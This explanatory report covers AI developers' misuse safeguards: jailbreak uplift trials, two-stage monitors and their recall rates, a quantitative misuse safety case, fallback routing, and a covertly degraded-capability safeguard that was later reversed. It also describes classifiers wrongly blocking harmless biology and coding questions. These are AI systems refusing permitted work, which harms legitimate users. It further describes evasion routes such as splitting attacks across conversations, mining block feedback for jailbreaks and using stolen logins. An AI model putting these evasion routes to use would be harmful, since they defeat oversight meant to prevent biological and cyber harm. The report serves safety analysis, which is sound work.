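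Anthropic tested the same argument more directly by asking 24 people with scientific training but no experience in biology to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight could use only internet search, eight also had a helpful-only model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The group with the helpful-only model wrote significantly better plans than the other two groups. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with internet search, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems. With such small groups, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic also warned against assuming that the result holds for other jailbreaks.

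Anthropic said it could not calculate the remaining risk of a catastrophe with confidence, and did not try. It did estimate that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak, which would get past its main defence, would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less. This would hinder some attackers more than others. At that rate, someone who needs help with a new problem every day for two months would get it on only 6 to 12 days. But someone who saves up dozens of questions could ask them all on one of those days and then work from the answers. Anthropic said it was unsure whether a short period of access could be enough, and left such cases out of its main analysis.

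### OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but treated it as High anyway. OpenAI also prepared for the risk that the agent might help experts create or modify known biological threats, which the definition of High doesn't cover.

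OpenAI sorted biological content by risk. Weaponisation covers help with tasks that have almost no legitimate use, such as evading the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders. High-risk dual use covers practical help with designing or growing a self-replicating biological agent, which vaccine researchers may also need. General scientific explanations count as low risk. OpenAI trained the model to refuse weaponisation requests and to keep its answers on high-risk dual-use subjects too general to act on. With this training alone, the model answered safely 87.9% of the time on prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs.

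A two-stage monitor ran on all of the agent's traffic, checking the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answers. The first stage, a fast classifier, checked only whether content was about biology, so it sent both a student's homework question and a request about a pathogen to the second stage. There, a reasoning language model classified the content and decided whether the user could see it.

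OpenAI reported recall and precision for each stage. Recall is the share of relevant content that the stage flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Stage | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Biology, among all conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous content, among biology conversations | 83.8% | 64.7% |

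As in other cascades, only the second stage's wrong flags block legitimate answers. About a third of its flags were wrong on this test, and OpenAI accepted that error rate to catch more dangerous content.

OpenAI measured the two recall rates on different material, so their product, about 80%, is not a reliable estimate of the share of dangerous content the monitor catches. It tested the topical classifier on examples that resembled ordinary traffic and the reasoning monitor on hard examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and cases on the border between high and low risk. The reasoning monitor probably catches more than 83.8% of ordinary dangerous requests. But a skilled attacker would look for the hard cases, so 83.8% may be the more relevant figure for the people OpenAI most wants to stop.

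Account enforcement was meant to catch people who kept trying. Automated systems and human reviewers looked for users seeking help with biological weapons. OpenAI could then ban them, try to keep them from returning under other accounts and, in extreme cases, report them to the police. In a rehearsal, OpenAI ran two days of red-teaming traffic through this process. It flagged every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned them all. However, red-teamers send many suspicious requests in a short time, and someone who spread a few careful questions over several months would be harder to notice.

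The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards over four rounds and found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI had shown AISI its policies and its monitors' reasoning, which an ordinary attacker would not have. OpenAI fixed all seven before launch, but AISI had not yet tested the updated system when OpenAI published the system card. The research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours on the agent and found three attacks that got past some of the layers. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasons and uses tools, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat the whole system.

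OpenAI also gave people without training in biology hour-long quizzes about making anthrax and the plant toxin abrin. Average scores on the abrin quiz were 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the anthrax quiz, they were 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. OpenAI designed the study to detect an improvement of at least 0.6 standard deviations. The results are evidence against an effect that large but do not rule out a smaller one, and an hour-long quiz is a weak substitute for a project that takes months.

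These arrangements soon became routine. In August 2025 OpenAI also treated the reasoning model in GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) noted that the new model was treated as High in biology, like "other recent models".

### An example safety case, step by step

Both companies gave evidence that their safeguards were hard to defeat, but neither calculated how much risk remained. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, sets out how a developer could calculate this. Its example is a hypothetical assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer has to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds less than an agreed amount of expected harm.

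The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of requests that represents what a novice would need to know. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer these requests, using any method, and the developer records how many answers each person has after each hour of work. An answer gets full credit if it is as helpful as one from the model without safeguards, and partial credit if it is less helpful.

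Banning red-teamers would interrupt this measurement, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A separate team estimates the penalty's length by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. The result is a curve, *E*(*r*), of the total time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests.

The next step turns effort into risk. Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers have a limited amount of time and that an AI model helps by letting them get further in that time. The expected harm per year is

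*R* = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to work, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*. Experts estimate *p* for a world without the assistant and for a world with an unguarded one. The developer then works out *p* for the guarded assistant from the effort curve:

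*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*)

*Q* is the number of requests that an attacker makes per day, so *r*/*Q* is the time that *r* requests take without safeguards. The equation states that an attacker with the guarded assistant reaches the same chance of success, but later, because of the time spent on evasion. The uplift is the harm expected with the guarded assistant minus the harm expected with no assistant. (The paper's printed formula for the world with no assistant uses the unguarded assistant's success curve, apparently by mistake.)

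In an invented example, attackers make 10 attempts a year, and a successful one kills 1,000 people. Four fifths of attackers give up after 60 days, and the rest after 150. Each day of useful work with the guarded assistant requires another day and a half of evasion, so 60 days gives an attacker only 24 days of help, and 150 days gives 60. The last row of the table assumes instead that the attacker spends 10 days finding a universal jailbreak, after which the safeguards have no effect.

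| | Chance of success, 60-day attacker | Chance of success, 150-day attacker | Expected deaths per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 4% | 160 | – |
| Unguarded assistant | 10% | 20% | 1,200 | 1,040 |
| Guarded, every request takes effort | 3% | 10% | 440 | 280 |
| Guarded, one jailbreak opens everything | 8% | 19% | 1,020 | 860 |

If every request takes effort, the safeguards remove 73% of the uplift. If one jailbreak opens everything, they remove only 17%.

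The last step is to respond when the risk rises, because people keep looking for jailbreaks after release. The developer keeps paying red-teamers, lets them buy jailbreaks on black markets as an attacker might, and recalculates the risk. If the risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly removed all protection. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the limit because attackers still needed time to finish long projects.

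### The weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model and write that some of its assumptions are false. A developer can compensate by choosing cautious values, though this works better for some assumptions than for others.

One assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed, but a famous jailbreak, or a model known to be good at biology, might persuade more people to try. In the example above, if the guarded assistant doubled the number of attempts to 20 a year, expected deaths would rise from 440 to 880 and the uplift from 280 to 720. This effect is hard to account for because nobody has good data on how many people attempt such attacks, let alone how many more might.

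The calculation also assumes that attackers keep asking the assistant for help however long it takes. With strong enough safeguards, the formula would give a negative uplift, meaning attackers would be less likely to succeed than if the assistant did not exist. Real attackers would stop using the assistant and go back to search engines. A developer should therefore never count the guarded assistant's risk as lower than the risk without it.

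The safety case covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It requires separate evidence that the assistant does not add much risk in other ways, and that evidence may be hard to get. One such risk, which concerns OpenAI, is that the assistant could help experts. Experts need fewer answers and can more easily tell when one is wrong, so the effort of evading safeguards and the lower quality of jailbroken answers give less protection against them.

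The assumption that there is a month to respond is the hardest to extend to other dangers. It is reasonable if an attack takes months of laboratory work, but a hacker may need only one answer from the model and may be able to use a working exploit the same day. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to apply where a few requests can cause serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. By early 2026, developers were facing that problem in cybersecurity.

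### Routing requests to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced its first large-scale routing for safety, which was for sensitive ChatGPT conversations rather than weapons. If a user seemed to be in acute distress, for example, ChatGPT could send the conversation to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen, because OpenAI expected the reasoning model to handle it better. Later fallbacks instead use a weaker model because it is less able to help with something dangerous. Both kinds of routing let the developer change the model in the middle of a conversation, so users may not know which model is answering them.

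Fallback to a weaker model began with safeguards for cybersecurity. In late 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programmers, as very capable in cybersecurity but still below the High level in its Preparedness Framework. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which chief executive Sam Altman called "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune. The framework required additional safeguards for a model with that rating.

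One of these safeguards was the fallback to GPT-5.2 for suspicious cyber traffic. OpenAI expected it to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no figure. The company warned that the fallback might reroute people doing legitimate security work, or work that merely looked similar.

Some users could have been rerouted without noticing. When OpenAI first described the system, only a test version of Codex's command-line tool showed a message when rerouting occurred. OpenAI promised to add the same message to its other applications within days. Until then, developers using OpenAI's API could check their request logs for the name of the model that had answered. The system was more visible by the end of April, when *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) described a rerouting notice and a command for reporting mistakes.

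Failing to tell users about a switch between models causes harm beyond the drop in quality. A programmer who doesn't know about the switch may blame their own instructions for a poor answer and waste time rewriting them. A company comparing models might give GPT-5.3-Codex a low score for answers that GPT-5.2 wrote. Users who are wrongly rerouted also can't report the mistake if they don't know it happened.

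OpenAI's early checks on whole accounts made mistakes more serious, because an honest user could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex even for ordinary programming. OpenAI planned to replace most of these account-level checks with checks on individual requests.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for security work, on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a dual-use request. OpenAI decided to ask for evidence about the person making such a request.

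At launch, individuals could verify their identity on a website, and companies could request access for a whole team. Researchers who needed more capable or permissive models could apply to a separate, invitation-only programme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams that find and fix flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

OpenAI still prohibited members with trusted access from stealing data, creating or spreading malicious software, and testing systems destructively or without permission. According to OpenAI, approval depends on the applicant's identity and intended work, the risks involved, and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Members can receive different levels of access, as in the React example.

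Unlike classifiers, identity checks make it harder for a banned attacker who used a real name to open another account, and they give the police a name to look for. But they are a weak guide to what a person will do. A dishonest employee of a real security company could pass, and so could someone who had stolen a member's login details. Anthropic had listed both routes, a threat actor who gets approved and one who exploits an approved customer, among the ways an attacker might get around its ASL-3 protections. Monitoring therefore remains necessary after approval, even though members are allowed to send many of the requests that would look most suspicious from anyone else.

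OpenAI also justified moving quickly by saying it expected many models with strong cyber skills, including some with public weights, to become widely available soon. If attackers were going to get such models anyway, defenders would benefit from having them first. This argument is strong if comparable models are only months away, but weaker if restricting access could keep these skills from attackers for years.

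### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic judged that the safeguards for Claude Mythos Preview were not yet ready for a general release. It gave the model only to selected partners, who could use it to find and repair flaws in important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

Opus 4 was open to the public, so Anthropic relied mainly on classifiers to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. With Mythos Preview, it relied mainly on restricting who could use the model. Restricting access avoids much of the dual-use problem in cybersecurity, because the partners need the exploits and flaw reports that a classifier would have to block for everyone else. It also avoids relying on a month-long response, which would be too slow if a public jailbreak let anyone produce working exploits.

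A partner's staff and systems can still be compromised, and a stolen login would give an attacker much more than a jailbreak of a heavily guarded model. Restricting access also leaves out defenders who have no connection to the partners, such as volunteers who maintain a small but widely used piece of software. How much this harms those defenders depends on how soon attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Until then, the partners have time to repair flaws before attackers can search for them with an equally strong model.

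## One model released in two versions, June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of similar strength to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had limited to selected partners two months earlier. The partners in Project Glasswing could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted. In its launch announcement, Anthropic set the same price for both, less than half that of Mythos Preview.

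Anthropic was now combining classifiers, its main safeguard for Opus 4, with restricted access, its main safeguard for Mythos Preview. The two names cover more than two configurations, because Anthropic also planned to give a small number of life scientists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cyber safeguards still on. A drug designer in that programme could get help with viral proteins but not with a software exploit. Lifting safeguards by field also limits the damage from a stolen login, because the thief gets only the capabilities the real user had a reason to have.

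### Four areas, four reasons

Fable 5 kept the narrow classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic already ran on its other recent models. The new classifiers covered four wider areas.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic was worried about exploits and about the model's ability to carry out other parts of an attack, such as scouting a target and moving from one compromised machine to the next. Anthropic expected many people to try to get past the safeguards, because cyberattacks can make money. It therefore blocked offensive work in general, including dual-use tasks that a defender might need.

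In biology and chemistry, Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough. It had designed its earlier classifiers mainly with novices in mind, but now had reason to worry about well-resourced groups doing dangerous research. The model had also become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, it outperformed software built specifically for proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic did not want to delay the release until it could distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones more precisely, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

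Distillation means training one model on another model's answers so that it picks up some of the same abilities. Anthropic had found large-scale attempts to do this with Claude and linked them to "authoritarian countries". Distillation can cause harm even if no single answer is dangerous, because someone could release a near-copy of the model without safeguards. With fallback, a suspected copier collects answers from Opus instead of Fable 5.

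The last area was the development of frontier models, the most capable language models. Anthropic's examples were the systems that prepare and run a model's first stage of training, the infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. It feared that Fable 5 would speed up other developers, whose models might pose similar risks with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but such terms do little to stop people who are willing to break them.

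The classifiers for distillation and frontier model development also protect Anthropic from competitors. This gave critics a reason to doubt the safety argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### The path of a cyber request

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 why a server program keeps crashing, and then asks it to exploit the crash to take over the server. Debugging a crash is ordinary work, so the probe's score will probably stay low and Fable 5 will answer. The second request should raise the score enough to trigger the language-model classifier. If the probe and classifier results together lead to a block, Opus 4.8 may answer instead.

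The programmer may not get the exploit from Opus 4.8 either, because that model has its own cyber safeguards. Anthropic directed people who needed help with dual-use security work to Opus 4.8 through its Cyber Verification Program. At launch, a security professional could have ordinary or verified access to Opus 4.8, or access to Mythos 5 as a Glasswing partner.

To train the cyber classifiers, Anthropic started with exchanges that broke its rules. It then altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. Over several rounds, automated red-teamers attacked the classifiers, and Anthropic added their attacks to the training data.

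Anthropic gave extra weight to long agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools such as a command line. It considered these tasks the main route to widespread abuse. They are also hard to judge from any one step. Administrators routinely list the machines on a network and check which software they run, but the same steps look like part of an attack if the model then tries stolen passwords on each machine.

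The model may already have done some of the work by the time such evidence appears. On a test of exploit writing, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns (rounds in which the model acts and receives the result).

### What happens after a block

What happens after a block depends on whether the user reaches the model through one of Anthropic's own products or through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call the model.

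| Product | After a block | How the user or developer can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps | The latest Opus model answers | A notice names the model |
| API, default setting | Nobody gets an answer | The response gives a category for the refusal |
| API, with automatic fallback turned on | The designated fallback model answers | The response records the fallback |
| Some other Claude products | The latest Opus model answers, and users cannot change this | The session log records an event |

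API developers can also write their own code to send a blocked request to another model. Either way, they have to make a choice that app users don't. If a company builds a tutoring tool on Fable 5 and keeps the default setting, some students who ask about cell biology will get no answer.

Anthropic's case for broad blocks on the API depends partly on Opus answering in place of a refusal. The case is weaker for developers who have not turned fallback on, because their blocked requests are refused.

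### Keeping traffic for 30 days

The classifiers check each conversation as it happens, using what that conversation contains. An attacker can exploit this by asking for each part of a hacking tool in a separate conversation. If every part looks harmless, the classifiers are unlikely to block any of them. Someone who can compare the stored conversations is more likely to notice that the parts fit together.

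Stored traffic also helps with jailbreaks that were unknown when first used. Once Anthropic learns of a new method, it can search the past month's conversations to find out who used it and for what. If those conversations had been deleted, even an updated classifier could not find this out.

The rule changed how Anthropic handled business customers' data. It applied to all traffic on models of this class, including traffic through other companies' platforms. Anthropic said it would not use the data to train models or for anything unrelated to safety. It also promised to log every time a person looked at the data and to delete it after 30 days "in almost all cases", but customers still had to trust Anthropic with their confidential data until then.

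### The hidden safeguard

For work on frontier model development, Anthropic at first let Fable 5 answer but made it less effective without telling the user, rather than having it refuse or using a fallback model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original passage from the system card, which listed three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the model's input text. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the developer adds to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights to change how the model behaves.

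These methods differ from the other safeguards because they change how Fable 5 itself works. A classifier can stop an answer, but it doesn't make the model worse at producing one. Anthropic later reported that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It disclosed the policy on page 13 of a 319-page document. In the launch announcement, it listed only the other three areas and said users would be told whenever a fallback occurred. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards (2026)*, an essay published the day after the launch, called the omission "quite misleading".

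Anthropic explained its reasons in a statement that Willison also quoted. It said a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to be robust to probing. Anthropic said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, which allowed a quick release with very few false positives.

The argument depends on how people search for jailbreaks. If the system reports every block, an attacker's program can try thousands of wordings, keep those that get through and vary them. The UK AI Security Institute had used feedback of this kind to find universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers. To resist such a search, a developer may have to block many requests that only resemble forbidden ones. If the only sign of a safeguard is a slightly worse answer, the program gets much less feedback to guide its search.

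*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* accepted that this was probably true, but asked why Anthropic had not then used hidden safeguards for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where misuse seemed more serious. One commenter expected Chinese developers to recognise the weakened answers within hours, but another doubted that this would be easy for someone who had never seen the model's full performance.

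### The objections and the reversal

The most common objection was that users could no longer assume a bad answer was an ordinary mistake. If Fable 5 wrote faulty training code, a researcher could not tell whether Anthropic had weakened the model on purpose. This doubt could affect many more people than the 0.03% estimate suggests, because anyone doing similar work might wonder whether they were affected. The essay's writer reported that friends working on AI safety hesitated to use Fable 5 because they could not tell whether their research would trigger the safeguard.

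Hiding the safeguard also made its mistakes harder to correct. User reports had helped Anthropic improve its earlier classifiers, but here, as with OpenAI's early rerouting, users could not report errors they hadn't noticed. The safeguard could also have become broader over time without outsiders noticing.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quoted Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, as writing that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior". Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared that the restriction would hold back the use of AI in research on diseases such as cancer.

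Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using the model for its own frontier research. He argued that if the aim was to slow AI development, the leading developer should stop using its best model for that research and let everyone else use it. According to Fortune (2026), he thought this would keep the frontier from advancing. His proposal would narrow the leader's advantage, but it doesn't address Anthropic's worry about developers with weaker safeguards, who would also get the model's help.

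Anthropic kept the restriction but agreed to stop hiding it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* dates the announcement to late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch. Requests about frontier model development would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as cyber and biology requests already did, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and revised the system card on 11 June.

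Anthropic warned that the change might lead to more false positives while it adapted the classifiers, but gave no new estimate to compare with 0.03%. One person who commented on the essay had already been switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The commenter thought the answer was good and would not have noticed the switch without the notice. This is some evidence that this kind of fallback can cause little disruption, but it also shows how easily a user could miss a hidden change.

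A test of the weights alone would not have detected Anthropic's hidden safeguard. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that training a model to behave a certain way cannot guarantee how it will behave in use, because the developer can alter it afterwards. It recommends that developers take guarantees about the running system as seriously as their published descriptions of how a model should behave.

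### Harmless questions that fell back

The day after the launch, the writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a notice that the system had switched to Opus. The question worked normally by the time the article came out. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of biology questions that triggered fallback "sometimes comically" broad.

Goldman reported that Dianne Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product, acknowledged at launch that the safeguards would stop some harmless requests. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined the company, called them "a little too trigger-happy". Anthropic soon said that it was tuning the biology and cyber classifiers to trigger less often. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reports that the company asked users to report mistakes with a feedback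 command, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form, depending on the product.

Some harmless questions fell back even though the classifier was working as intended. Anthropic had chosen to send most biology questions to Opus, so it had trained the classifier to flag even a harmless question about proteins. Better training can reduce confusion between biology and other subjects, but ordinary biology questions will still fall back unless Anthropic narrows the policy. Blocking such a broad subject creates a large safety margin, but the restrictions fall mostly on biologists.

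Thezvi still thought the release was worthwhile. Users could not have had Mythos 5, so the alternative to falling back to Opus on 5% of requests was using Opus for all of them. This argument is good for app users, who lose little by trying Fable 5 and sometimes getting Opus. It is weaker for API users who get no answer, or for anyone who cannot accept the 30-day storage of their data.

Wrongful blocks did not fall steadily after launch. Fable 5 was suspended later in June, and when it returned, Anthropic added a classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

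### Measuring a model that switches to another

Fallback also made it hard to measure how good Fable 5 was. A tester who includes the answers from Opus 4.8 gets a score for a mixture of two models. A tester who counts refusals as failures gets a score that depends heavily on how many questions happen to concern biology or hacking, and one who leaves those questions out changes the test.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected the experiences of several independent testers. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with Opus answering the refused questions and one with refusals counted as wrong. Counting refusals as wrong lowered the score on its overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

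If both scores come from the same run, that drop consists entirely of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus answered correctly, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the questions. The second score reflects how many questions the classifiers blocked more than it reflects the model's knowledge of science.

On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards switched to Opus partway through. Tasks that trigger a cyber or biology classifier may be harder, which could explain part of the gap. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, did not record the switch in the answer, so the testers had to search separate log entries to find which tasks Opus had taken over.

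Anthropic had the same problem in its own tests, although it could compare Fable 5 with Mythos 5. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Fable 5 fell back in 20.9% of trials but lost about 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus. Perhaps the stronger model would have helped most in the trials that fell back, or switching models mid-task hurt performance. With only 445 trials for each model, chance could also explain part of the difference. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of more ordinary software repairs, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Mythos 5 80.3%.

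Anthropic did not report a Fable 5 score for ProgramBench. The test requires a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form, which the cyber classifiers block. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning with secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the puzzles for 30 days.

Independent testers could not avoid these difficulties by testing Mythos 5 instead, because only selected partners had access. Evidence about the underlying model therefore had to come from Anthropic and the few outside organisations it allowed to run tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Scores for the guarded version can also go out of date without any change to the weights, because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time.

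### Why the fallback rates differ

The rates that testers reported are mostly far above Anthropic's launch figure of under 5%, but they count different things.

| Source of the rate | What it counts | Share refused or switched to Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's launch figure | Sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | Test tasks | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge | Questions | 9% |
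| Anthropic's run of Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Trials | 20.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI, biology and cybersecurity | Questions | Nearly 100% |

Some of the difference arises because many benchmarks are full of hard science and technical problems, whereas ordinary users also ask for help with letters and spreadsheets. Length matters too, because a task with a hundred steps gives the classifiers many more chances to trigger than a single question does.

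Converting a rate per session into a rate per request also requires knowing how long the sessions are and what happens after the first block. In each of the invented cases below, 5 of 100 sessions include a fallback, but the share of requests that Opus answers ranges from 0.25% to 51%.

| Invented case | Requests answered by Opus | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions have 20 requests. Five sessions have one fallback each, and the user switches back at once | 5 of 2,000 | 0.25% |
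| All sessions have 20 requests. Five sessions fall back on the first request and stay on Opus | 100 of 2,000 | 5% |
| 95 sessions have 5 requests. The other five have 100 each, and Opus answers them all | 500 of 975 | 51% |

Anthropic's figure includes fallbacks that stopped dangerous requests, so it is not a false positive rate either. Anthropic published it on launch day from what it called "early data", so it does not reflect how the public used the model after launch.

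Even an accurate average would be a poor guide to how often any particular user sees a fallback. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* makes this point about security researchers, chip designers and other groups whose work the classifiers are most likely to affect. If 95 accountants never saw a fallback, 5 virologists saw one in every session, and all 100 were equally active, the average would be 5% of sessions.

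## What the safeguards changed in the measured risk, June 2026

Fallback rates measure the safeguards' burden on users. Measuring how much risk the safeguards remove requires comparing the same weights with and without them, and Anthropic's June 2026 system card contains most of the figures for that comparison. Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5 with all safeguards off. It gave no separate scores for Fable 5 because the classifiers triggered consistently across these tests, so Opus 4.8 would have answered instead. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no uplift over Opus 4.8.

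If that is right, Opus 4.8's scores are a good estimate of the capability an attacker gets from Fable 5, and the classifiers can remove at most the difference between Mythos 5's scores and Opus 4.8's.

### From a crash to a working exploit

The size of the gap depends on how much of an attack a test covers. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the work of writing an exploit into 16 steps, or flags, grouped into five tiers. Its 41 tasks use known bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Edge. The model gets the vulnerable source code, the patch that fixes it and up to 300 turns.

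| Tier | What the model has to do | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Run the code that the patch changed | 2 |
| 4 | Trigger the bug, for example by causing a crash | 3 |
| 3 | Gain controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox, which is meant to contain the damage from a bug | 4 |
| 2 | Gain access to memory outside the sandbox | 5 |
| 1 | Take control of the program and run any code | 2 |

A program checks each flag and changes the expected answers every time, so a model cannot pass by claiming success or reusing an old answer.

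Mythos 5 captured 10.75 flags on average and Opus 4.8 captured 5.56. The two easiest tiers contain five flags, so 5.56 is roughly what a model would score if it always triggered the bug and rarely got much further. Other patterns could produce the same average, but *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported this one in the models tested in May. All of them could reach or trigger the bugs, but only Mythos Preview could reliably get out of the sandbox. Mythos 5 ran code of its choice on more than half of the 41 bugs.

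The safeguards cut the average number of flags captured by about half, from 10.75 to 5.56, but flags do not measure harm. A model that has the patch can capture the first two flags mostly by reading it, and Lee and Brumley treat those two as a floor. Most attackers would gain far more from the last flag than from the first five. If the safeguards hold, they therefore reduce the danger by more than the drop in flags.

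Anthropic reported three other tests. In its OSS-Fuzz test, the model searches without hints for unknown flaws in fully patched open-source programs and tries to exploit what it finds. The test has about 830 starting points in 228 projects. Mythos 5 took control of the program on 13 targets, while Opus 4.8's best result was a single run that reached the third of five grades.

CyberGym is a less demanding test, in which the model gets a description of a known flaw and has to reproduce it, usually by making the program crash. In the Firefox test, the model gets crashes that an earlier Claude model found in Firefox 147 and has to turn one into an exploit that copies a secret file. Anthropic ran this test on Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's outer sandbox, so it is easier than attacking the full browser.

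| Test | Measure | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8's score as a share of Mythos 5's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Known flaw reproduced | 83.8% | 78.1% | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Any memory crash | 80.0% | 61.5% | 77% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Ability to corrupt memory by writing to it, or better | 32.4% | 18.2% | 56% |
| ExploitBench | Average flags captured | 10.75 | 5.56 | 52% |
| Firefox 147 | Working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | 10% |

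Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 are almost equally good at reproducing a crash, but Mythos 5 is ten times as likely to turn one into a working exploit. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program and then failed to finish. Judged by the CyberGym scores alone, the safeguards would seem to make little difference. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, made a similar point about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Both models scored close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them, which hid a large gap in exploit development.

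These shares are relevant to the earlier condition for fallback, that the weaker model should keep a smaller share of the harm than of the value. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 keeps about a tenth of the stronger model's success rate. On CyberGym it keeps nearly all of that rate, so switching to Opus 4.8 does little to stop someone who only wants to reproduce a crash. The switch may still stop someone from exploiting the crash, because Opus 4.8 usually fails at that step.

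The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated networks. The model completed an attack on one company network from start to finish in 6 of 10 attempts. Neither it nor any other model AISI tried completed an attack on a similar network with basic security added. AISI judged that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly secured networks once it was inside them. The simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack. AISI compared Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so its results do not show how the model compares with Opus 4.8.

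Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk levels, which covers models that still need human input to complete large operations. It added the new blocks anyway because of the test results.
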